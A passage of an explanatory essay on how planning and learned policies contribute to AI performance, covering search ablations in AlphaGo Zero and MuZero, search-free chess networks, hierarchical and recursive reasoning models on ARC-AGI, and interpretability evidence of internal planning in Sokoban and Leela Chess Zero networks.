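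The low rate limits how many plans a person can consider in the time available. According to Zheng and Meister, people can follow only one line of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. If a traveller needs five seconds to think through each plan, checking all 1,024 would take her 85 minutes, but her train leaves in 40. She therefore depends heavily on a good shortlist.

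## Machines with their planner removed

Programmers can test how well a game-playing program does without planning by turning off its search, leaving everything it has learned intact, and having it play against the complete version. Nobody can switch off a person's planning this way. Turning off the search also leaves the program's other parts undamaged, whereas damage to one part of a brain often spreads to others. "Level" here means a rank in a control hierarchy, with a planner above a learned policy. Timescale matters too, because a program can search during training as well as during play.

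### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. It has two parts, a neural network and a tree search, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe in detail. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search uses both outputs to look ahead:

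1. It starts from the current position and follows moves through positions it has already examined. At each one it takes the move with the highest $Q + U$. $Q$ is the average value of the positions found so far after that move. $U$ is a bonus proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the network's probability for the move and $N$ is how often the search has tried it.
2. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once.
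3. The search updates $Q$ and $N$ for every move along the path.
4. After 1,600 rounds, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program favours the moves that the search tried most often.

For example, suppose $U$ is exactly $P/(1+N)$. The network gives move A a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it five times with an average value of 0.1. Move B has a probability of 0.3, and the search hasn't tried it. A scores 0.1 + 0.6/6 = 0.2 and B scores 0 + 0.3/1 = 0.3, so the search tries B. If the network values the resulting position at −0.4, B's score drops to −0.4 + 0.3/2 = −0.25 and the search goes back to A. A move with a probability of 0.001 would get such a small bonus that the search might never try it. The network therefore supplies a shortlist, much as habit does for the traveller.

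Silver and colleagues held a tournament in which each program had five seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network without search, which played the move it rated most probable, reached 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. If the usual formula holds for a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program.

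The network alone was still a strong player. Its rating was only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and beat the European champion in 2015. The 2,130-point difference doesn't measure what share of the skill comes from search, because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 10,000 to every rating would leave the predicted game results unchanged.

The comparison also understates what search contributed, because search produced the targets from which the network learned. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

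$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the network's value $v$ toward $z$, the actual result of the game. The second moves its probability $p_a$ for each move toward $\pi_a$, the probability that the search gave that move. The last term keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 0.1, but the search raises it to 0.6. Training then pushes the network toward 0.6, and the next search starts from the improved probability. AlphaGo Zero repeated this over 29 million games in 40 days.

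Turning off the search during the tournament therefore left the results of millions of earlier searches in the network. But the search depended on the network just as much, since a search guided by an untrained network is weak. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, yet the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. This suggests that search and self-play together provided better training targets than human examples, but separating the effect of search from that of self-play requires training without search.

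### Removing planning from learning and from acting

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed the planner from MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that doesn't start with the rules. MuZero learns its own model of what follows from each action. The model only has to predict future rewards, values and good moves, not what the screen or board will look like.

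MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose the actions that generate experience during training, and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues switched each use on and off separately in eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and controlling simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy scored 0% and the full program scored 100%.

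| Where MuZero searched more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both purposes during training, and in the final test | 100% |

Deeper search added 53.3 points, of which 43.6 (82%) came from searching during training and only 9.7 from searching in the test. The two uses of search in training added 21.8 and 20.0 points separately and 43.6 together, so their gains barely overlapped. This division is rough because medians don't have to add up. Removing the planner only after training would have made it look almost unimportant.

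These averages combine very different results across tasks. Search in the final test gave only a small boost in most tasks, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the program must swing a jointed pendulum upright. Even the lowest-scoring version in the table did some planning, since it used its model to look one step ahead when it computed targets.

MuZero still learned reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go, when Hamrick and colleagues limited its search to two steps deep during training. More search didn't always help. The median score was 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations per move in the test than with the usual number, possibly because errors in the model accumulate over long imagined sequences.

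Replacing MuZero's learned model with the real game simulator didn't solve this problem. When Hamrick and colleagues tried it, the median gain was only about 2 points. They then tried a search that considers every action in turn instead of starting with those the policy suggests, and performance collapsed even with the simulator. MuZero had learned the values of positions that its policy tends to reach, so its values for unusual positions were often wrong, and a search that visited them chose bad moves. This is strong evidence that MuZero's planner needs the policy's suggestions to choose good moves as well as to search faster.

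If the planning view is right, a planner should help most in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then giving it new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly. Search with the simulator helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below those of a program trained directly on the new kind of maze. The result is disappointing for the planning view but not decisive, because the goal stayed the same in the new mazes.

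MuZero remains a standard example of how planning and learning support each other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that search improves the training targets and training improves later searches, and it lists successors that handle chance events, more complicated actions and learning from recorded data. However, Hamrick and colleagues measured their percentages on eight tasks, and they warned that many popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, may not require sophisticated reasoning. If so, the ablation would make planning look less useful than it is.

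### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the rate at which search during training can replace search during play in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, the general version of AlphaGo Zero, and then varied how many positions they could examine per move.

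On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much computation in training cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. Suppose a program has to examine 450 positions per move to reach a certain rating. With ten times the training, a network of the same size would need to examine about 30, and with a hundred times, 2.

More training takes less total compute than more search only if the program will play enough moves. If the original training used as much compute as choosing a million moves, ten times the training adds the compute of nine million moves. It then saves fourteen-fifteenths of the compute for each move, so the savings match the extra training after about 9.6 million moves. More search is therefore more efficient for a single game, while a popular game server would use less compute with more training.

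Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective than computation during training, and was surprised that one could so easily be exchanged for the other. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position.

Jones's programs were trained largely by planning. They examined 64 positions for every move they played in training, and the networks learned from the results. The trade-off is therefore between searching during play and searching earlier, with a network to store what the earlier searches found, rather than between planning and learning. The exchange rate might be quite different for a program that learned without any search.

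Jones also found that a program with twice as much training computation as its opponent wins about two-thirds of the time. In a game where the highest random number wins, a player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent also wins two-thirds of the time. Training may therefore resemble best-of-n sampling, with more computation producing a larger pool of strategies to pick from, though Jones thinks the match could be a coincidence.

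*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) later reported similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago. It estimates that if the same law holds for Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have reached higher ratings in the same training time with networks up to a hundred times larger. Larger networks take longer to evaluate each position, though, which matters in timed games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) still cites Jones's trade-off as an established result. Developers of language models now have a similar choice between using computation for training and using it for reasoning written out in text, but the rate Jones measured applies only to small-board Hex.

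### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) moved all the explicit search in chess into the preparation of the training data. They collected 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15.3 billion estimates. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each, which adds up to 8,864 days, or about 24 years, on a single processor.

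They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. The largest version had 270 million adjustable weights. The program scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It therefore compares alternatives, but no part of it generates the positions that would follow.

The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search and 99.8% for Stockfish. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. To solve a puzzle, the network also had to get every move in a sequence of several moves right.

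Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs with and without search. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type, each have one part that suggests moves and another that evaluates positions, so either part can play alone.

| Program | Suggested moves only | Position values only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
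| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | – | 2,299 (scores moves) | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | – | 2,711 |

Search raised AlphaZero's chess rating by 693 points over playing its network's suggested moves alone, and Leela's by 566. Compared with choosing moves by position values alone, the gains were 478 and 440 points, but that method already looks one move ahead because it evaluates the position each move leads to. All four gains are far smaller than AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 points in Go, but the games, networks and search times differ, so this isn't good evidence that search matters less in chess.

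The network without search finished 412 points below its teacher, so its expected score against the teacher is about 9%. Ruoss and colleagues couldn't say whether a larger network would close the gap. A network trained this way is also unlikely to become much better than the engine that labels its data, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept improving because each round of training improved its next searches.

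The most widely quoted figure from this work is a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. The same network reached only 2,299 against other programs, perhaps because people resign in lost positions while programs play on and exploit mistakes. The network also had some help from search, because in clearly won positions it sometimes switched between several winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish, and if Stockfish's evaluation confirmed the estimates, it played the move Stockfish rated highest. This probably had little effect on how often the network reached winning positions, but it did affect whether it went on to win.

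On the view that learning did the optimizing beforehand, this network is close to a pure case of amortized optimization. It shows that a policy can play very good chess in positions it was not trained on. Its skill came from examples that a direct optimizer took 24 processor-years to produce.

In 2024 there was already a better way to build such a network than training it to copy Stockfish. Leela's developers published a transformer adapted to chess that outperformed Ruoss and colleagues' networks at a similar size with less computation. Researchers have since looked for planning inside networks of this kind and found signs of look-ahead in Leela's. "Without search" therefore means only that the program around the network does not search, since the network itself may do some of the same work.

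### Planners above workers

A search that uses a network is one way to put a planner above a policy. Another is to train two policies, one of which sets goals for the other. This is called hierarchical reinforcement learning. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied it in a simulated four-legged robot that had to get around a U-shaped corridor or push blocks out of its way or to a target. In the most successful system, the higher policy chose a nearby location every ten time steps, and the lower policy was rewarded for moving toward it. This system learned the tasks, while a single policy made almost no progress.

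The higher policy doesn't plan in the sense used here, because it outputs a location without predicting what would happen if it chose another. It could still help in training or help the robot explore, because it makes fewer decisions and they are about places rather than the forces on each joint. A robot that takes 100 steps, each in a random direction, typically ends up about 10 steps from where it started. If it picks a new random direction only every ten steps, it ends up about 32 steps away and sees much more of its surroundings.

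To separate the two explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary single-policy agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. This "shadow" agent had no hierarchy but got all the benefits of the other agent's exploration. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks, as long as it learned from rewards added up over several steps, but it did worse in the corridor task. They then gave single-policy agents simpler exploration methods inspired by hierarchy, and these agents also became competitive.

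So in these tasks the higher level mostly helped the robot find useful experience, and a single policy could perform the tasks afterwards. Hamrick and colleagues later found something similar when MuZero searched only to choose its actions during training. The higher level still mattered, because without it or a substitute the robot would hardly have learned anything. The finding is also limited to four tasks with one simulated body, and the researchers had already decided that goals should be locations, which is much of what makes a hierarchy useful.

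### Two reasoning models and a missing hierarchy

In June 2025, Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, made a stronger claim for hierarchy. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes HRM, a small network with 27 million weights and two modules inspired by the brain. A slow high-level module is supposed to plan, while a fast low-level module works out the details. The paper reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Much larger language models of the time scored lower, including o3-mini-high at 34.5%.

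ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, scored HRM on puzzles that weren't available online and got 32%, which it considered impressive for such a small model. Its paper *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that when it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the training setup, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. Nobody had tuned the transformer for the task, and HRM used more computation, so the two-module design may contribute less than 5 points.

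ARC Prize credits three other things. The first is a loop around the whole network that feeds its answer back in for another attempt. (ARC Prize calls it the "outer loop", but it runs while the system works on a puzzle, so it isn't an outer loop in the sense of training or evolution.) One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. As in MuZero, the benefit came mostly from training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one in the test scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

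The second is training on the puzzles in the test. HRM trained on the example pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles, though not on their answers, along with 560 other puzzles. When ARC Prize left out those 560, the score only fell from 41% to 31%. When HRM answers a puzzle, it also receives a code identifying the puzzle instead of the examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training. This makes HRM hard to classify. Its answers come from a trained network, which resembles amortized optimization, but the network learned from the puzzles it had to solve, which is closer to direct optimization.

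The third is data augmentation, which means training on rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each puzzle. HRM's developers used 1,000 copies per puzzle, but 300 worked almost as well.

Other researchers reached the same conclusion about the hierarchy. A later paper with nearly the same title, *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), reports that removing the high-level module and doubling the layers of the low-level one left performance about the same. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then built the Tiny Recursive Model, which has no separate planner. It uses a single network that repeatedly revises its answer and has about 7 million weights, roughly a quarter as many as HRM. According to ARC Prize, the model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where HRM had scored 2%.

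This is good evidence against the claim that a planning module produced HRM's results. It is weaker evidence about planning in general, because only the high-level module's name and slower updates suggested that it was a planner. Nobody had shown that it predicted and compared anything. Repeated revision also doesn't fully explain the smaller model's score. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) attributes much of that score to having the model answer many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote, which is closer to best-of-n sampling. ARC Prize had found that this kind of voting made little difference to HRM.

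By 2026, many researchers had stopped treating the two modules as important. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) analyzes them as one because earlier ablations had found that the division wasn't the main reason for HRM's performance. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the refinement loop the defining theme of the 2025 competition. The question is still partly open because ARC Prize's ablation covered only grid puzzles, while HRM also solves very hard Sudokus and finds the shortest paths through mazes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) again examines the two modules separately. It alters their activity only on problems such as Sudoku, because ARC puzzles vary so much that ablation results on them are hard to interpret.

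### One model in two harnesses

The newest comparison of this kind involves a much larger system, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. A harness is the program that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

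The model was the same both times, but what it could remember was different. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, only the notes Astra writes carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

The 37-point gap does not measure the contribution of planning, because neither harness removes a planner. Astra was planning even in the Standard harness, where its notes included ordered lists of future actions. That harness removes much of the record of earlier reasoning, so the model lacks memory, as the early reactive robots did, and has to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

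ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before acting, which comes closer to a test of planning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the other. Switching from the Standard harness to the other added 61.5 points with no reasoning effort and 35.9 with the maximum. Reasoning and memory therefore overlap, as the traveller's habits and planner do when either could find the best plan. Some of this overlap may appear only because a score of 96.7% leaves almost no room for improvement. Reasoning might still matter on a harder test.

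The lowest setting also doesn't remove the planner. Astra could still write plans in its notes, and it might compare moves inside the network without writing anything down. The Standard scores don't rise steadily with effort, since "none" did twice as well as "low". The settings were made for users of a product, not to separate planning from the lower-level parts.

Comparisons between models are misleading if they mix the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and condensing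 conversations tripled its scores, with no change to the model's weights.

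## Planning inside game-playing networks

Training may produce a planner inside a network even when nobody designed one into it. Researchers have looked for such planners most thoroughly in two networks, one that plays a box-pushing game and one that plays chess. "Level" here means a level of description, where single units are at the bottom and the plan they make up is at the top.

### Probes and interventions

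A network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from these numbers. The usual kind scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers train the weights on cases where they already know the answer.

Suppose a probe predicts from two activations whether a box will later move left or right. Its weights are (2, −1) for "left" and (−1, 1) for "right". If the activations are (3, 1), "left" scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and "right" scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the probe predicts left.

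A successful probe may have computed the answer itself from a description of the board. To check this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw board, or on a network with random weights. If that probe does much worse, the trained network computed most of the answer.

A network can also contain information that doesn't affect what it does. To test for this, researchers intervene by changing activations while the network runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In the example, adding the weights for "right" twice turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), so "right" now scores 2 and "left" scores −1. If the network then pushes the box right, those activations helped control the push, but if it still pushes left, the probe had found information the network wasn't using.

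### A network that pushes boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small board with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban from rewards, without a model of the game or a search algorithm. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. Each layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Networks of this design were already known to play better with extra time before acting, but that effect might come from good rules of thumb rather than planning.

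Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. For both, the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers came from the rest of the game, since both depend on future moves.

The probes did far better than probes that received only the raw board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares to the 32 numbers for a single square improved the probes only slightly, so the network stores its plans for a square at that square's place in memory. The probes' predictions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

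The network extended several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, it marked an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. These revisions look like evaluation, but they come from individual levels, so they are weaker evidence than the measurements.

In one of those measurements, Bush and colleagues gave the network extra thinking time by making the player stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which added 15 passes. With each pass, the probes generally became better at predicting what the player would later do. This shows that the network was settling on a plan, but not that the plan was improving, since a bad plan can also predict behaviour. However, the network began to solve more levels with extra time at about the same point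 in training as its plans became easy to read, which suggests that it used the time to improve them.

The interventions used 400 levels that offered a short route and a long one, either for the player or for a box. At every step, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route, which it wouldn't normally take. For comparison, they repeated the test with the weights of untrained, random probes.

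| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results varied widely among the five probes, so the difference for boxes in layer 1 isn't very convincing. The other differences are much larger, and the one for boxes in layer 3 is especially clear. Changing the plan changes what the network does, as the planning view predicts.

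### How a route grows square by square

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels, which they call path channels, hold the planned routes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the player will push a box on that square to the right.

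Stopping the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next made the network solve 57.6% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the number solved by 10.5%. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the number solved by 41.3%.

Experiments on the path channels also revealed a weakness of probes. Changing the channels for the player's movement made the network take a chosen alternative action in 53.2% of cases, while changes based on a probe for the same movement did so in only 20.7%. The probe had relied partly on channels that varied with the plan but did not control it.

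The network extends a route with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. Each kernel covers only a square and its immediate neighbours. Some kernels copy a high number to the next square in the channel's direction, and others copy it backward.

In a simplified case, a corridor has seven squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, so the box needs six pushes to the right, one from each of squares 1 to 6. The network starts by marking square 1, where the box is, and square 6, where the last push onto the target starts. In the next round, the marks spread to squares 2 and 5. One round later they reach squares 3 and 4, and the route is complete. Extending the route from the box alone would take five rounds instead of two.

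Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Because these kernels are weaker, routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

Walls put negative numbers into the path channels. The kernels that lengthen routes also spread these numbers, which erase a dead end starting from its far end. In one level, a route growing back from the target went straight through a junction, turned at one wall and ran into a second. Negative numbers then spread back along this dead end until the other branch at the junction became active and connected to the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the numbers at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it.

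When two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other, and the one with slightly higher activity soon shuts down the other. Removing the connections between the channels left both routes active.

The network usually chooses the shorter of competing routes, even though the path channels don't measure length. Routes grow only a few squares per pass, so a short one tends to reach its box first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

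### A planner made of simple parts

Each unit in the Sokoban network follows a fixed rule that depends on nearby numbers, much like a unit in a Hopfield network, and none compares two complete routes. Together, the units predict where pushes will lead, drop routes that run into walls, and select one of those that remain. So the network plans, although no single unit does. The planning and the units' rule-following are the same events described at different levels.

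The network meets the definition of planning in at least a limited way, since a route into a wall loses because of where it leads. When two routes both work, the winner may only be the one that connected first, so one could fairly object that the network doesn't compare consequences in that case.

The network learns the kernels during training, then uses them to work out a route for each level. It does more than recall stored routes, since it trained only on 10 × 10 boards but solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4. They also had to replace its final stage, which only fits boards of the original size.

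Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a product of training that itself optimizes. This is clearly right on the broad definition of optimization. But Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, who introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), defined an optimizer more narrowly, as a system that searches internally for something that scores highly on an objective. It is less clear that the network meets this definition. Taufeeque and colleagues see the path channels as similar to a score for each action, but the channels don't represent the penalty that training gave for every step. The explanation of the network is also incomplete, since 21 channels have no label, although the main mechanisms were also found in four other trained networks.

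### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provided the first evidence of this kind for chess. It studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, without the search normally used with it. Unlike the Sokoban network, this network can't repeat a calculation, because it processes each position in a single pass through 15 layers. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

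"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela Chess Zero's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it moves the knight.

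To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's preferred move. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original one, a method called activation patching. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, had an average effect large enough to cut it only to about 37%.

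The transformer passes information between squares through 360 attention heads, one of which often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, blocking that connection had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe also identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. These results come from difficult puzzles that the network solved, so they are weak evidence of how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

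Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compared several. Cruz (2025) examined this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network were comparing where the two lines led.

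Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, though the evidence for the seventh was hard to interpret. The effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, and it was especially important when checkmate was near. In puzzles where the first three moves all ended on different squares, no single head had much effect. A general search routine wouldn't obviously depend on such details, and Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

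### Forgotten puzzles

Even if the network looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested which move the same network would have chosen at each layer by applying its final stage, which turns activations into move probabilities, to the activations of earlier layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but no longer did by the end. They collected 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles.

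Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check whether the middle layers had used look-ahead to find the move. Probes could identify the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Patching the third move's destination again had an unusually large effect. In puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer, blocking the one attention connection removed it from first place 29.9% of the time. So look-ahead contributed to these solutions, though the correct move often stayed first without that connection.

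In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten moves, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Late layers give more weight to keeping the king safe and reducing the opponent's threats, which is sensible in most games but wrong when giving up a queen forces checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations. Their most effective vector made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

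The 71.7% figure probably overstates how many suppressed solutions the vector restored. With the vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the ordinary set that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier choice to restore. Attacking moves often solve puzzles, so a general push toward attack can raise the score by itself. But random vectors did much worse, so the vector's direction matters.

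Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them, so the training goal wasn't at fault. Late processing spoils some brilliant moves, but it makes the network a much better player overall. In a tournament, the full network had a rating of 2,268, compared with 1,670 for a version that used the second-to-last layer's choices.

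A planner can therefore be present, and even affect the probabilities, without deciding the action. If someone ablated the look-ahead on a puzzle where the network finds the solution but then forgets it, the network would probably still play the wrong move. The planner would seem to contribute nothing, even though it had helped to find the solution. Probing could lead to the opposite mistake if someone took the presence of a good plan as a sign that the network would follow it.

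### Learned patterns and unfamiliar positions

Critics doubt that Leela's network searches at all. The LessWrong post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* argues that the network may instead have learned patterns that span several moves. Such a pattern could include the squares that pieces will need to reach later, so patching those squares would have an effect even if the network never worked through a sequence of moves.

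The post reports a test of the network on 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning first move. Among those that led to checkmate, the network did better on long problems than on short ones, though one would expect the reverse from a player who calculates. A player who had seen a forced checkmate would also be close to certain of winning, but the network estimated White's chance at only about 40% when it found the right move, compared with about 30% when it didn't.

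A researcher from the original look-ahead study replied that these problems were probably too hard. The network might have picked many of the right moves because they looked natural, which is why the original study left out puzzles that a weaker network could solve. This is a good explanation of the low estimates, and it means the test provides little evidence about easier puzzles. But the researcher also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the critic allowed that it might occasionally help. The two couldn't think of an experiment for which they would clearly predict different results.

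Unfamiliar positions might test whether a network has a general method of working out moves, because such a method should keep working when the patterns change. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a chess network on Stockfish's choices, leaving out positions that can arise only after a pawn becomes another piece. On puzzles with such positions, including boards with three white queens, the network's first move matched Stockfish's 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on familiar puzzles.

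The network did less well in full games of unfamiliar chess variants. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, 99.4% of its moves were legal, but it fell from third to fifth place in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last. Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start, so the drop in Chess960 suggests that the network relies partly on familiar positions. Against opponents on the website Lichess, it was about as strong in Chess960 as in ordinary chess, though many of those opponents may also depend on memorized openings.

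These tests measured behaviour, and Mészáros and colleagues didn't check whether the network was looking ahead internally. It could have looked ahead correctly in the shuffled games and still misjudged the positions it reached. The Sokoban network is a better example of a method that carries over to new situations, since Bush and colleagues also saw it form plans on boards with extra boxes and on boards where walls appeared during play. Repeating the patching experiments on shuffled positions would be a more direct test for Leela. If the third move's destination mattered as much there as in ordinary puzzles, it would be harder to attribute the effect to memorized patterns.

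## Planning inside language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it makes one pass through its layers, and its basic training rewards it only for predicting the next token. It could still plan in its activations, by settling on a later word before it writes the words that lead up to it, or it could write out a plan as text and then follow it. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call the first implicit planning and the second explicit planning. "Level" here means a rank in a control hierarchy, where a plan for a line or an answer is above the choice of each word.

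### A rhyme chosen before the line

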